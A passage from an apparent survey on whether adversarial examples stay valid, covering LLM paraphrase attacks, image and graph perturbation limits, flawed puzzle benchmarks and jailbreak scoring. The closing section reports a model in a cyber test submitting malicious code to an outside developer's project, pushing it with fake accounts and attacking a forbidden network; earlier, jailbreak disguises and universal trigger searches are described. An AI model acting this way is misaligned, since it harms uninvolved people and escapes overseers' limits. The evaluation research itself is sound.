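Researchers first used language models to improve the old method. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a model to find synonyms for the most influential words. Other studies, such as *PromptRobust* (2023), applied the older kinds of edit to prompts. Five volunteers judged that at least 85% of the sampled *PromptRobust* prompts kept their meaning. Newer attacks have a language model rewrite the whole text, which avoids the clumsy wording that comes from changing one word at a time.

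*Q-FAKER* (2025) had four people label both the original and altered texts from two datasets. Their accuracy fell from 84% to 82% on one dataset and from 97% to 94% on the other, far less than the 17-point drop for the nine older attacks. Four people are too few for a precise estimate, but comparing accuracy on the original and altered texts is the right method.

Altered text can be fluent without keeping the original meaning. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), three PhD students compared altered abstracts of research papers with the originals and scored them from 0, for a completely different meaning, to 2, for the same meaning. Abstracts altered by an attack called PAIR averaged below 1. PAIR was designed to make chatbots break their rules, which doesn't require preserving a text's meaning, so anyone who uses it for a robustness test has to add that constraint.

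Liang and colleagues build the constraint into the search. Their attack, SECA, rewrites multiple-choice questions so that a model gives a wrong answer and a false explanation. One language model proposes rewrites. A second, more capable one checks the promising candidates and accepts a rewrite only if all of these hold:

- the original and the rewrite each imply the other;
- the rewrite adds no information;
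- it omits nothing essential;
- it keeps the meaning;
- it has the same correct answer.

Checking that the original and altered texts imply each other catches changes that a one-way check would miss. For example, changing "the film is dull" to "the film is long and dull" adds a claim, but the altered sentence still implies the original, so a check in only that direction would accept the change.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) uses the same two-way test for a different task. The attacked model receives a question and a document to answer it from, and the attack rewrites only the question. An attack succeeds if the model's answer is no longer faithful to the document and a language-model judge classifies the two questions as equivalent. The attack success rate therefore excludes rewrites that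 the judge classifies as invalid.

On documents containing deliberate falsehoods, an attack that swaps synonyms succeeded on 10.7% of questions against Llama-3.1-8B, while a version of SECA, which rewrites whole sentences, succeeded on 60.7%. The comparison somewhat favours SECA because it checks equivalence as it searches. The synonym attack used a similarity measure that needs less compute, and the judge checked its results only at the end. Filtering after a search understates what a better-constrained search could find.

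### Checking the judge

Language models make it practical to check thousands of rewrites, but their mistakes can bias the result. Sharma and colleagues had two people check 150 examples and measured each person's agreement with the language model judge using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.680 and 0.639 for equivalence, and higher, at 0.799 and 0.860, for whether answers were faithful to the document.

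Kappa doesn't distinguish between wrongly rejecting a rewrite, which removes a valid success from the attack's count, and wrongly accepting one, which may add an invalid success. To correct an attack success rate, the evaluator needs the judge's precision, the share of accepted rewrites that people also accept.

Liang and colleagues report that SECA made no equivalence errors in their main comparison with another attack. But they measured this with the same model that had filtered the rewrites, so the result was almost guaranteed. Their comparison of this checker with two human annotators is more informative. The checker accepted every rewrite that either person accepted, but one person accepted only 77.4% of the rewrites it accepted, and the other only 67.7%. These figures are consistent with a sample of just 52 rewrites, of which the checker accepted 31, so they are very uncertain.

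SECA got Qwen-2.5-7B to give a wrong answer and a false explanation at least once in 30 tries on 36.86% of questions. Multiplying this rate by the two precision figures, as a rough correction for invalid rewrites, gives about 25% to 29%, still well above the 10.19% for the original questions. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation reduces 81.24% to between 55% and 63%, no higher than the 63.52% for the original questions. The true reduction could be smaller, because a question with an invalid rewrite may also have had a valid one that worked.

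The judge may be less precise on successful attacks than on ordinary rewrites. The search tends to select rewrites that change the correct answer, so any that the judge misses are likely to end up among the successes.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) found a similar effect with synonyms. Its attack searched for sentences on which a synonym swap would change a sentiment classifier's answer. People gave the same label before and after the swap for 85% of the original sentences, but for only 71% of the sentences the search found.

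Some instructions to the rewriting model make invalid examples more likely. Sharma and colleagues told their adapted version of PAIR to preserve meaning but also suggested that it introduce ambiguity. An ambiguous question is not equivalent to one with a single reading, and the best response to it may be to ask for clarification. In about 23% of PAIR's successes against commercial models, the target refused, hedged or said that it lacked information. People should check those cases first.

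An evaluator can reduce these problems by using one model to filter rewrites during the search and a different one to score the final examples. People should then check a random sample of the successes that the second model accepted, because wrongly accepted examples inflate the attack success rate.

If a question has a definite answer, the evaluator can check the rewrite more directly by having a strong model that is not under test answer it without seeing the original. If the model's answer matches the key, the rewritten question probably still has the same correct answer. If the answers differ, a person should work out the correct one. For "24 = 3p", the model would answer 8, which would show that the rewrite had changed the question.

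## How large a change to an image or a graph can be

For images, evaluators usually limit the size of the perturbation instead of asking people whether the true label has changed. A program can enforce this limit, so the evaluation is easy to run and repeat. But some common limits are large enough for the true label to change.

### What a pixel limit allows

CIFAR-10 contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, horse and truck. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so a photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually divide these numbers by 255 so that they range from 0 to 1. They measure a perturbation with a *norm*, a formula that combines the changes to all the numbers into a single size.

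| Norm | What it measures | Common limits on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Largest change to any one value | 8/255 |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 0.5 |
| ℓ0 | Number of pixels changed, by any amount | 5 to 20 |

Croce and colleagues use the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 limits in RobustBench. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they use an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The pixel counts come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), which allows up to 100 changed pixels on ImageNet.

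Under the 8/255 limit, an attack may change all 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 steps, or about 3% of the range. A common method, *projected gradient descent*, repeatedly moves each value a little in the direction that increases the model's error. After each round, it brings any value that has changed by more than 8 steps back to the limit. RobustBench's standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks.

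The choice of limit greatly affects the result. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports a classifier that is right on 95.13% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, 91.74% under attack at 2/255 and 72.03% at 8/255. Raising the limit from 2/255 to 8/255 therefore increases the attack success rate from 3.6% to 24.3% for the same model.

Tramèr and colleagues write ε\*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of an image x. A limit on perturbation size is safe for x only if it is smaller than ε\*(x). ε\*(x) differs from image to image, but evaluations use one limit for all of them. A perturbation with a small ℓ2 size can completely cover a tiny object in a photograph.

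### When keeping the same answer is the mistake

If the limit is larger than ε\*(x), a model can be wrong because its answer did not change. The vulnerability detector that still answers "safe" after an attack has introduced `<=` makes this mistake. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an *invariance-based adversarial example*. Starting from an image x that the model gets right, the altered image x\* meets three conditions:

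- the model gives the same answer: f(x\*) = f(x);
- the true label has changed to another class: O(x\*) ≠ O(x), and O(x\*) is not "un-labelable";
- the change is within the limit: ‖x\* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The familiar adversarial examples are *sensitivity-based*: the model reacts to a change that should not matter. In an invariance-based example, the change alters the correct label but the model's prediction stays the same, which the usual scoring counts as a success for the model.

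Any ℓ2 limit will either allow some changes that alter what an image shows or exclude some that are harmless. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, and the other adds random noise too faint to notice. Both changes have an ℓ2 size of 19. If the limit is above 19, a model must label the pineapple a goldfinch to get a perfect score. If it is below 19, the evaluation doesn't test whether harmless noise of that strength makes the model misclassify the image.

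With a better distance, the noisy goldfinch would be closer to the original than the pineapple is. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* with the true label if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are closer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The proof uses a nearest-neighbour classifier. With an aligned distance for handwritten digits, we could store one labelled example of each digit and give any new image the label of the closest example. If the new image is a 7, alignment guarantees that the stored 7 is closer than the other nine examples, so the label is always right. Conversely, given a perfect classifier, we can define the distance between two images as 0 if it puts them in the same class and 1 otherwise, and that distance is aligned.

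The lemma rules out a perfect distance, but a conservative limit may still be possible, since it only has to be smaller than ε\*(x) for the images in the test. However, a small limit excludes most harmless changes, including the crops and borders that pirates add to a boxing match. Croce and colleagues accept this, describing robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient.

They also list alternatives that may match human perception better, including rotations and shifts, changes of colour, Wasserstein distances (which measure how far brightness would have to move across the image) and changes to a neural network's internal representation of the image. Each can include changes that are enormous in a pixel norm, but the lemma still applies. Rotating a handwritten 6 far enough makes it a 9, so somebody still has to limit the rotation.

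### Handwritten digits that people relabelled

Tramèr and colleagues studied the problem on MNIST, a dataset of greyscale handwritten digits. Researchers often allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With a limit of 0.4, black can become 0.4, a dark grey, and white can become 0.6, a light grey. With a limit of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey.

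They looked for label-changing perturbations in two ways. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then altered the original towards that image as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 random digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A label counted as changed if at least 70% of them agreed on a new one.

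| Limit per pixel | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People agreed unanimously on the labels of 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. At a limit of 0.4, the program missed most of the changes that a person could make, so a failed automatic search is poor evidence that a limit is safe.

The researchers also tested a published model with a mathematical proof that, for 87% of the test digits, no change within 0.4 could move its answer away from the dataset's label. On the handmade images, the model agreed with people only 12% of the time. This follows almost directly from the 88% of images on which people had switched to a new label, because the model kept the old one. The proof is correct, but the label it guarantees is wrong for most of these images.

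By the usual measure, a classifier that always agreed with people would have a robust accuracy of at most 12% on the handmade images, far below the certified model's.

Real models show a similar reversal. At 0.4, an undefended network had a robust accuracy of 0%, compared with 60% for the defended model Binary-ABS. On the images that people had relabelled, the undefended network's predictions matched the new labels 51% of the time, compared with 8% for Binary-ABS. The samples are small, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained models to withstand larger and larger perturbations. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

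A model can ignore such changes and still do well on ordinary test images, as a simplified version of an example in the paper shows. Each input has two numbers. The first is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second is +1 or −1, and in this dataset its sign almost always matches the label. A classifier that reads only the second number is right on almost every test input, and no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. Its robust accuracy at a limit of 0.99 is therefore nearly perfect. But changing the first number by just over 1/2 reverses the true label, so a change within the limit can make any correct answer wrong.

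The handwritten digits in MNIST are centred and straightened, which may allow similar shortcuts. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in this dataset, though it would be of little help with handwriting in general.

These results do not show that 8/255 is too large for photographs, since 0.4 is almost 13 times that limit. The cited studies of photographs also used larger changes. One made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain with a limit of 16/255, and another reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images at 25/255.

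### Invalid images at the usual CIFAR-10 limit

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the 8/255 limit itself. They first trained the most robust classifier they could, using 300 million different synthetic images. It correctly classified 93.68% of unaltered images and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

Progress since then has been slow. Their model was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for this limit in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also listed it first in June. The 75.28% that Bunzel's survey gives for the most robust model is an AutoAttack result, and a stronger attack lowered it to 73.10%. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), but the April leaderboard did not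 include their model. ImageNet is harder even at half the limit. A November comparison in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a classifier whose accuracy falls from 79.1% to 53.1% under AutoAttack.

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger models and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained models of many sizes and fitted a formula to their *loss*, a measure of error:

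loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the size of the model, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. With perfect synthetic images, the paper's estimate of E is 0.48. Its linear conversion from loss to accuracy, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss, then gives an accuracy ceiling of about 90%.

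This ceiling is a rough estimate. Another formula they fitted gives an E of 0.52, which converts in the same way to about 87%. The estimate also relies on a long extrapolation. They estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model.

To see what might cause a ceiling, they examined the 2,629 images on which their best model had failed under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 classified the attacked versions and marked their confidence as low or high. The three people also classified the originals. If they classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, the three people's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%.

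Bartoldson and colleagues found that 727 of the model's 2,629 failures, or about 28%, were on invalid images. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. An estimate that about 10% of the attacked images are invalid would put the share of failures higher, at well over a third, since the model fails on about 26% of the images. The two figures differ because a person can misread a valid image.

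Even the 28% figure is uncertain and could be too high or too low. If an attacked image looks equally like a dog and a horse, four raters who guess between the two have about a 69% chance of producing at least two correct answers, which would make the image "valid". On the other hand, CIFAR-10 photographs are tiny, and some are hard to recognise even unaltered. The reported averages imply that the three people misclassified more than one in ten of the originals, so some of the error that the paper attributes to the attack was already there. Three colleagues who work on the subject are also a very small sample.

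In 39% of the invalid images, the model and most of the people gave the same wrong class. The attack had made these images look like something else, such as a bird or a deer, rather than just blurring them, but the benchmark still counted the model's answers as errors.

We can estimate the valid attack success rate from these counts. The model classified 9,368 of the 10,000 original images correctly, and AutoAttack then made it misclassify 1,997 of those, a raw attack success rate of 21.3%. The model had already misclassified the other 632 images before the attack, and the paper does not report how many of them were among the 727 invalid images. If none of the 632 were invalid, the valid rate is 13.6%, and if all of them were, it is 20.3%. The lower end is more plausible, because people recognised most of the originals.

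Bartoldson and colleagues instead correct the score by removing the 727 images from the test set, which raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This probably gives the model too much credit, because although AutoAttack found an invalid image within the limit, a smaller change might have fooled the model and kept the true label. Nobody inspected the 7,371 images for which the model's answer still matched the dataset's label, and some of those may have changed class too.

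Invalid images are likely to become more common as models improve. An attack can fool a weak model with changes that look like noise to a person, but a robust model ignores much of that noise, so the attack has to alter features that people also use. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that images made by attacking robust networks mislead people more often than those made by attacking ordinary ones. A limit that kept images valid when researchers tested it on weak models may therefore be too large for a robust one.

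The 727 invalid images already matter for rankings because they make up 7.3% of the test set, while only 3 percentage points separated first and fifth place on RobustBench in April 2026.

### How many edges an attack can change

The true label is much harder to check by eye in a graph than in an image. A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations, and a common task is to predict each paper's field. A *graph neural network* combines a node's features, such as the words in the paper, with those of its neighbours. Attacks usually add or remove up to a fixed number of edges at the target node. If a paper has only two citations, an attacker who is allowed four changes can replace all of its neighbours.

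Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, avoided the difficulty by generating graphs from known rules. Each graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of being neighbours if they were in the same class and a 0.15% chance if they were not, so a typical node had about three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. The nodes also had numerical features, whose averages for the two classes were K standard deviations apart.

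Because the researchers knew the rules, they could calculate any node's most likely class before and after an attack, and they used that class in place of the true label. A few added edges can change it, because each edge to a class makes that class 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely relative to the other. For example, if a node has three neighbours in class A and one in class B, the odds, ignoring its features, are 4.2², or about 18 to 1, in favour of A. If an attacker adds six edges to nodes in class B, the odds become 4.2⁴, or about 311 to 1, in favour of B.

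The table shows the percentage of nodes whose most likely class could change within each limit.

| Limit on changed edges | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 46.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| As many as the node has | 55.4 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Two more than the node has | 99.4 | 51.7 | 9.1 |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | *68.4* | *92.6* | *99.3* |

When the features were even weaker than at K = 1, the most generous limit allowed a change of class for every node. The 99.4% figure is the share of nodes for which at least one permitted change alters the most likely class. It is not the share of successful attacks that are invalid, because the same limit also permits genuine adversarial examples. The problem mostly disappears when the features nearly determine the class by themselves.

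Gosch and colleagues call a model *over-robust* if it keeps its answer after edge changes have altered the most likely class, which is the graph version of an invariance-based example. All the graph neural networks they tested were over-robust. They compared the total number of edge changes a model withstood with the number it withstood before the most likely class changed. For one common network at K = 0.5, with as many changes allowed as the node had edges, 30.3% of the measured robustness was over-robustness.

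That figure comes from a weak attack, which links the target node to nodes of the other class with similar features. The network's output barely changes, because the new neighbours look like the target. Under Nettack, a stronger attack, the share fell to 11.4%. Correcting for over-robustness could change the ranking of models by robustness considerably when the attack was weak, but the ranking held up when the attack was strong.

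A model that ignores the edges is immune to every attack on them, but at K = 0.1 the features alone allow at most 50.8% accuracy, which is hardly better than guessing. Gosch and colleagues found that 43% of this model's apparent robustness was over-robustness. A better remedy was *label propagation*, which passes the known labels of other nodes along the edges. Adding it to the network above cut the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

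Their theory also qualifies the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe. They prove that, if the best possible classifier defines when a label changes, a model can avoid both kinds of error on a newly added node without losing accuracy. The trade-off comes from rewarding the model for keeping its answer even after the correct label has changed.

However, the most likely class is not always the true label. Suppose an automated account on a social network adds links to dozens of real people. Based on the graph, the most likely class may now be "real person", but the account is still automated. As with the programmer who disguises their style, the example is valid evidence that such accounts can escape detection, but weak evidence of a flaw in the model.

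This makes results on real graphs hard to interpret. On Cora-ML, a network of citations between machine-learning papers, the median prediction for papers with a single edge withstood more than ten edge changes. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness in the most stable quarter of predictions, but ten misleading citations shouldn't change a prediction if the paper's words make its field clear.

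### Choosing a limit for a new dataset

If attackers can make visible changes, as people who pirate boxing broadcasts can, it is better for an evaluation to allow those changes and have people label the results than to limit how much each pixel can change.

An evaluator who needs a limit can look for the size of change at which labels start to change. For large limits, someone can try to turn images into another class by hand, as Tramèr and colleagues did. At 8/255, such edits are hard to make in an image editor, but a robust classifier can help, because an attack that pushes it towards a chosen class tends to add features of that class to the image. People who have not seen the originals then label the altered images, with "can't tell" as an option. Even if they give all 50 images in a sample their original labels, the true share of changed labels could still be nearly 6%.

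For graphs, the limit on edge changes should depend on how many edges the node has, since three changes make little difference to a node with a hundred neighbours but can make a large difference to a node with two. The evaluator can also generate synthetic graphs with similar numbers of edges and equally informative features, then calculate how often a node's most likely class changes at each limit.

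Reporting results at several limits, along with the share of images that people labeled differently at each one, helps readers judge how many of the extra failures at a larger limit may be on images whose true label has changed.

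## Altered questions, odd prompts and staged scenarios for current language models

Many recent tests of language models have no automatic check, such as a compiler or a pixel limit, to reject invalid inputs. Researchers enlarge a puzzle, add a sentence to a maths problem, disguise a harmful request, or invent a scene in which a model could misbehave. Each method can produce failures caused by the test rather than the model.

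### River-crossing puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle that they made larger until the models failed. The test is scored like an attack, in that the question changes and a wrong answer counts against the model, but it isn't strictly an attack because nothing searched for the worst case. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the researchers concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable reasoning capabilities".

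In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river by boat. An actor may not be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, and the boat cannot cross empty. The boat held two people when there were two or three actor–agent pairs, and three people when there were more.

Lawsen (2025) correctly objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three. *River Crossing Problems* (Efimova, 2018) studies the same rule in an older puzzle about jealous husbands. It gives the smallest boat that works as two places for up to three couples, three places for four or five, and four places for six or more.

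The proof that six pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three people is short enough to check by hand. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so everyone is in pairs. The first trip that puts agents on both banks carries at most three of them, so it leaves at most three pairs on the far bank. Someone then has to bring the boat back. If all the agents on the far bank return, the group has to start again. Otherwise one complete pair returns, which leaves at most two, and sending one pair across again only restores the three. The only other way forward is for all the agents still on the near bank to cross together and collect their actors later. With five pairs there are three such agents, who fit in the boat, but with six pairs there are at least four, who do not.

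A program could have found the fault before the experiment began. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 2^(2n+1) possible arrangements of the people and the boat for n pairs. For six pairs there are 8,192 arrangements, which a computer can search in well under a second.

The correct answer to the impossible puzzles was "they can't cross", but the scorer accepted only a list of moves. Lawsen writes that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. The comment includes no River Crossing answers, so it doesn't show that any model did recognise this. A model that confidently listed illegal moves was wrong even on an impossible puzzle, but it would get the same score as one that gave the right answer.

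In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. In their reply to critics, they explain that these puzzles need a boat for four, which changes the puzzle's structure, but they do not plainly admit that the original versions were impossible. They add that their conclusion still holds because most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Those failures are valid because three pairs can cross in a boat for two, so this is a good defence, though a limited one.

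But the failures may not apply to other reasoning models. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable puzzles, ten times each. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs and reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. In a boat for four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, over and over until everyone is across. This takes 197 crossings but almost no planning, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. It also supports Shojaee and colleagues' point that the larger boat changes the puzzle.

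The mistake is also easy to repeat. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues state the correct rule, but later say that puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat have many solutions, when they have none. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) checked which sizes were solvable before testing and used a four-person boat for the larger puzzles. Results for the four-person boat should be reported separately because it makes the puzzles much easier.

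### Answers too long to write out

Lawsen's second objection concerns the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time. With n disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move, and Shojaee and colleagues allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The solution for 12 disks fits within that limit, at about 41,000 tokens, but the solution for 13 needs about 82,000. Failing to list the moves for 13 disks is therefore not evidence about how well a model reasons. The revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12 disks.

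This explains the failures on only the largest puzzles, because accuracy had already collapsed at around eight disks. Lawsen accepts this but suggests that models cut long answers short before they have to, citing one output that stopped "to avoid making this too long". Two results count against that explanation. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at about eight disks.

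Strict marking, where one wrong move fails the whole answer, could also make a small weakness look like a collapse, but it cannot be the whole explanation here. A model that got one move in 40 wrong would almost never complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks, but it would also fail more than half the time with five disks, which need 31 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, so its error rate per move must have risen as the puzzle grew.

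Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This tests a different skill, because the program is famous and a model may remember it. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the algorithm didn't help them carry it out step by step. A model can know a procedure and still be bad at following it, so an evaluator has to decide which ability the test should measure.

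All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to models available at the end of 2026. The checks are still useful. Before testing any model, the evaluator should run a solver on every puzzle, confirm the full answer fits within the output limit, and make sure the scorer accepts "no solution" when that is correct.

### Irrelevant sentences in mathematics problems

Another kind of test adds a sentence that shouldn't matter. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 study by some of the same researchers as *The Illusion of Thinking*, did this with school mathematics problems. Here is an invented example:

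> A shop sells 12 red pens and 8 blue pens. Three of the pens are scratched. How many pens does it sell?

The answer is still 20. But if "scratched" were changed to "returned", a reasonable person might answer 17. As with `<` and `<=`, a very small edit can change the true label.

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, describe CatAttack, which searches for text that makes a model fail when added to a problem, without changing the problem's meaning. They started with 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had answered correctly. A second model repeatedly added text before or after each problem, and revised the result when an automatic check found that the meaning had changed. The attack made V3 fail on 574 problems (35%). The altered versions of 114 of these also appeared to make DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, fail.

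People then examined the apparent successes against R1. Only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the original, even though the attack included a check for this. The researchers solved the altered problems themselves, and among those that had kept their meaning, R1's answer differed from theirs in about 80% of cases. In the other 20% or so, R1's answer matched theirs, so the automatic scoring must have been wrong. Multiplying the two percentages gives 48%, so about 55 of the 114 apparent successes were valid.

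The researchers took three sentences from the successes, choosing ones that could go with any problem. The paper's examples show how hard it is to be sure that a sentence is irrelevant.

| Added sentence | Answers given in the paper, before and after | Correct answer to the original | Change in R1's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to save at least 20% of earnings | 4,000 → 4,625 | 4,000 | 1.7 times |
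| A remark that cats sleep for most of their lives | 7/128 → 7/32 | 7/128 | 1.0 times |
| A question asking if the answer could be around 175 | 171.43 → 160 | 160 | 2.0 times |

In the first example, the problem is to find the monthly revenue of Kim's shop. Kim spent $25,000 to open it, has monthly expenses of $1,500, and recovers the opening cost in ten months. The monthly profit must therefore be $2,500 and the revenue $4,000. But if Kim follows the advice in the added sentence and saves 20% of the profit, only 80% is left to cover the opening cost, so the profit has to be $3,125 and the revenue $4,625. This is the answer the model gave, and the paper counts it as an error. The model seems to have treated the advice as part of the problem. That is probably a mistake, but not one of arithmetic, and some people would make it too.

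In the third example, Jim and Bob together weigh 200 pounds, and subtracting three times Jim's weight from Bob's leaves a quarter of Bob's weight. Bob therefore weighs 160 pounds, so either the paper lists the two answers in the wrong order or the added sentence corrected the model's mistake.

The remark about cats is clearly irrelevant and the model's new answer is clearly wrong, but one example doesn't show that the remark caused the error, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. According to the abstract, the remark more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. But in the results, it made no difference to R1 and raised the error rate by 24% for a smaller model trained on R1's outputs.

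In the headline result, the three sentences together tripled R1's error rate, from 1.50% to 4.50% on 225 problems. The higher figure counts a problem if any of the three sentences led to an error, which gives the model three chances to fail. If R1 has a 1.50% chance of error on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, three attempts with no added sentence would produce at least one error about 4.4% of the time. The table's separate results for each sentence are a fairer comparison, and they suggest that two of the sentences had some effect. R1 came out in January 2025, so even these figures describe an old model.

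*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (2018) included the kind of control that CatAttack needs. The study added phrases to questions about tables, and its researchers checked by hand that the phrases had no content. Phrases containing words known to mislead the model lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Other phrases lowered it only to 27.1%, so most of the drop came from the choice of words rather than from adding text.

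Evaluators can also fix the correct answer in advance. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), each prompt contains a marked passage for the attacker's text, with an instruction to ignore everything inside it, followed by a problem such as adding two numbers. The correct answer is therefore the same whatever the attacker inserts, and nobody has to judge whether the text is relevant. The design tests whether a model obeys the instruction, but not whether it can tell for itself what matters in an ordinary problem.

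For ordinary problems, the evaluator should have someone solve each altered version without seeing the original, and keep only the versions whose answer is unchanged. The model should then get the same number of attempts at the original problem, the altered one, and a version with a bland sentence added that was not chosen by a search.

### Replies that break the rules but help nobody

The simplest way to score a test that asks a chat assistant for harmful help is to count every reply except a refusal as a successful attack. *StrongREJECT*, a benchmark from 2024, argued that this method exaggerates how well attacks work, because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be vague, wrong or off topic, and so useless to someone who wants to do harm.

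Scores based only on refusals are even less reliable when an attack heavily disguises the request. A disguise that hides the request from the model's safety training may also make it harder for the model to understand, so the model doesn't refuse but doesn't provide much either. If a developer later trains the model to understand disguised text better, its replies may become more useful to an attacker while the refusal rate stays the same. The score would miss that increase in danger.

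Odd-looking prompts can still be valid tests of robustness. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes an automatic search for short strings that make a model give a chosen answer. The strings succeeded on nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions given to the question-answering model used in the search. They also worked to some extent on models not used in the search, so an attacker can look for such a string on one model and try it on another.

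An attacker can type such a string even though no ordinary user would, so these successes are evidence against a claim that the assistant resists deliberate misuse. As with gibberish variable names, they are poor evidence about ordinary use.

An altered prompt must still make the original request. To check this, the evaluator can show it to someone who hasn't seen the original and ask what it requests. If the request is hidden in a code, that person will need the key. Someone who knows the subject should then judge whether the reply would help with the original request more than a simple web search would. If a language model judges the reply instead, people should check a sample of its "harmful" verdicts, as discussed in the opening section.

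Applying the same disguise to harmless questions with known answers is also a useful check. If the model's accuracy on them drops sharply, many of its replies to disguised harmful requests are probably poor too, which is a reason to doubt a high success rate.

### Misbehaviour in a scene that may not be real

Testing whether a model will misbehave is harder than testing what it can do, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes about its own tests. These tests place models in simulated scenarios where they have an opportunity to misbehave. A model that treats the scenario as a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it infers that nobody would be harmed.

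In July 2026 AISI discovered that models it was testing in a cybersecurity exercise were targeting some real people. The models' task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs, in 10 of which a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

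In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose developer had no part in the exercise, then used fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never accepted the code. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that the incident caused no real-world harm.

Some tasks in the exercise had the same fault as the river-crossing puzzles. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), their instructions prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of its 10 runs with these instructions. Cyber Daily reports that AISI thinks the lack of an apparent solution pushed models towards more transgressive ones.

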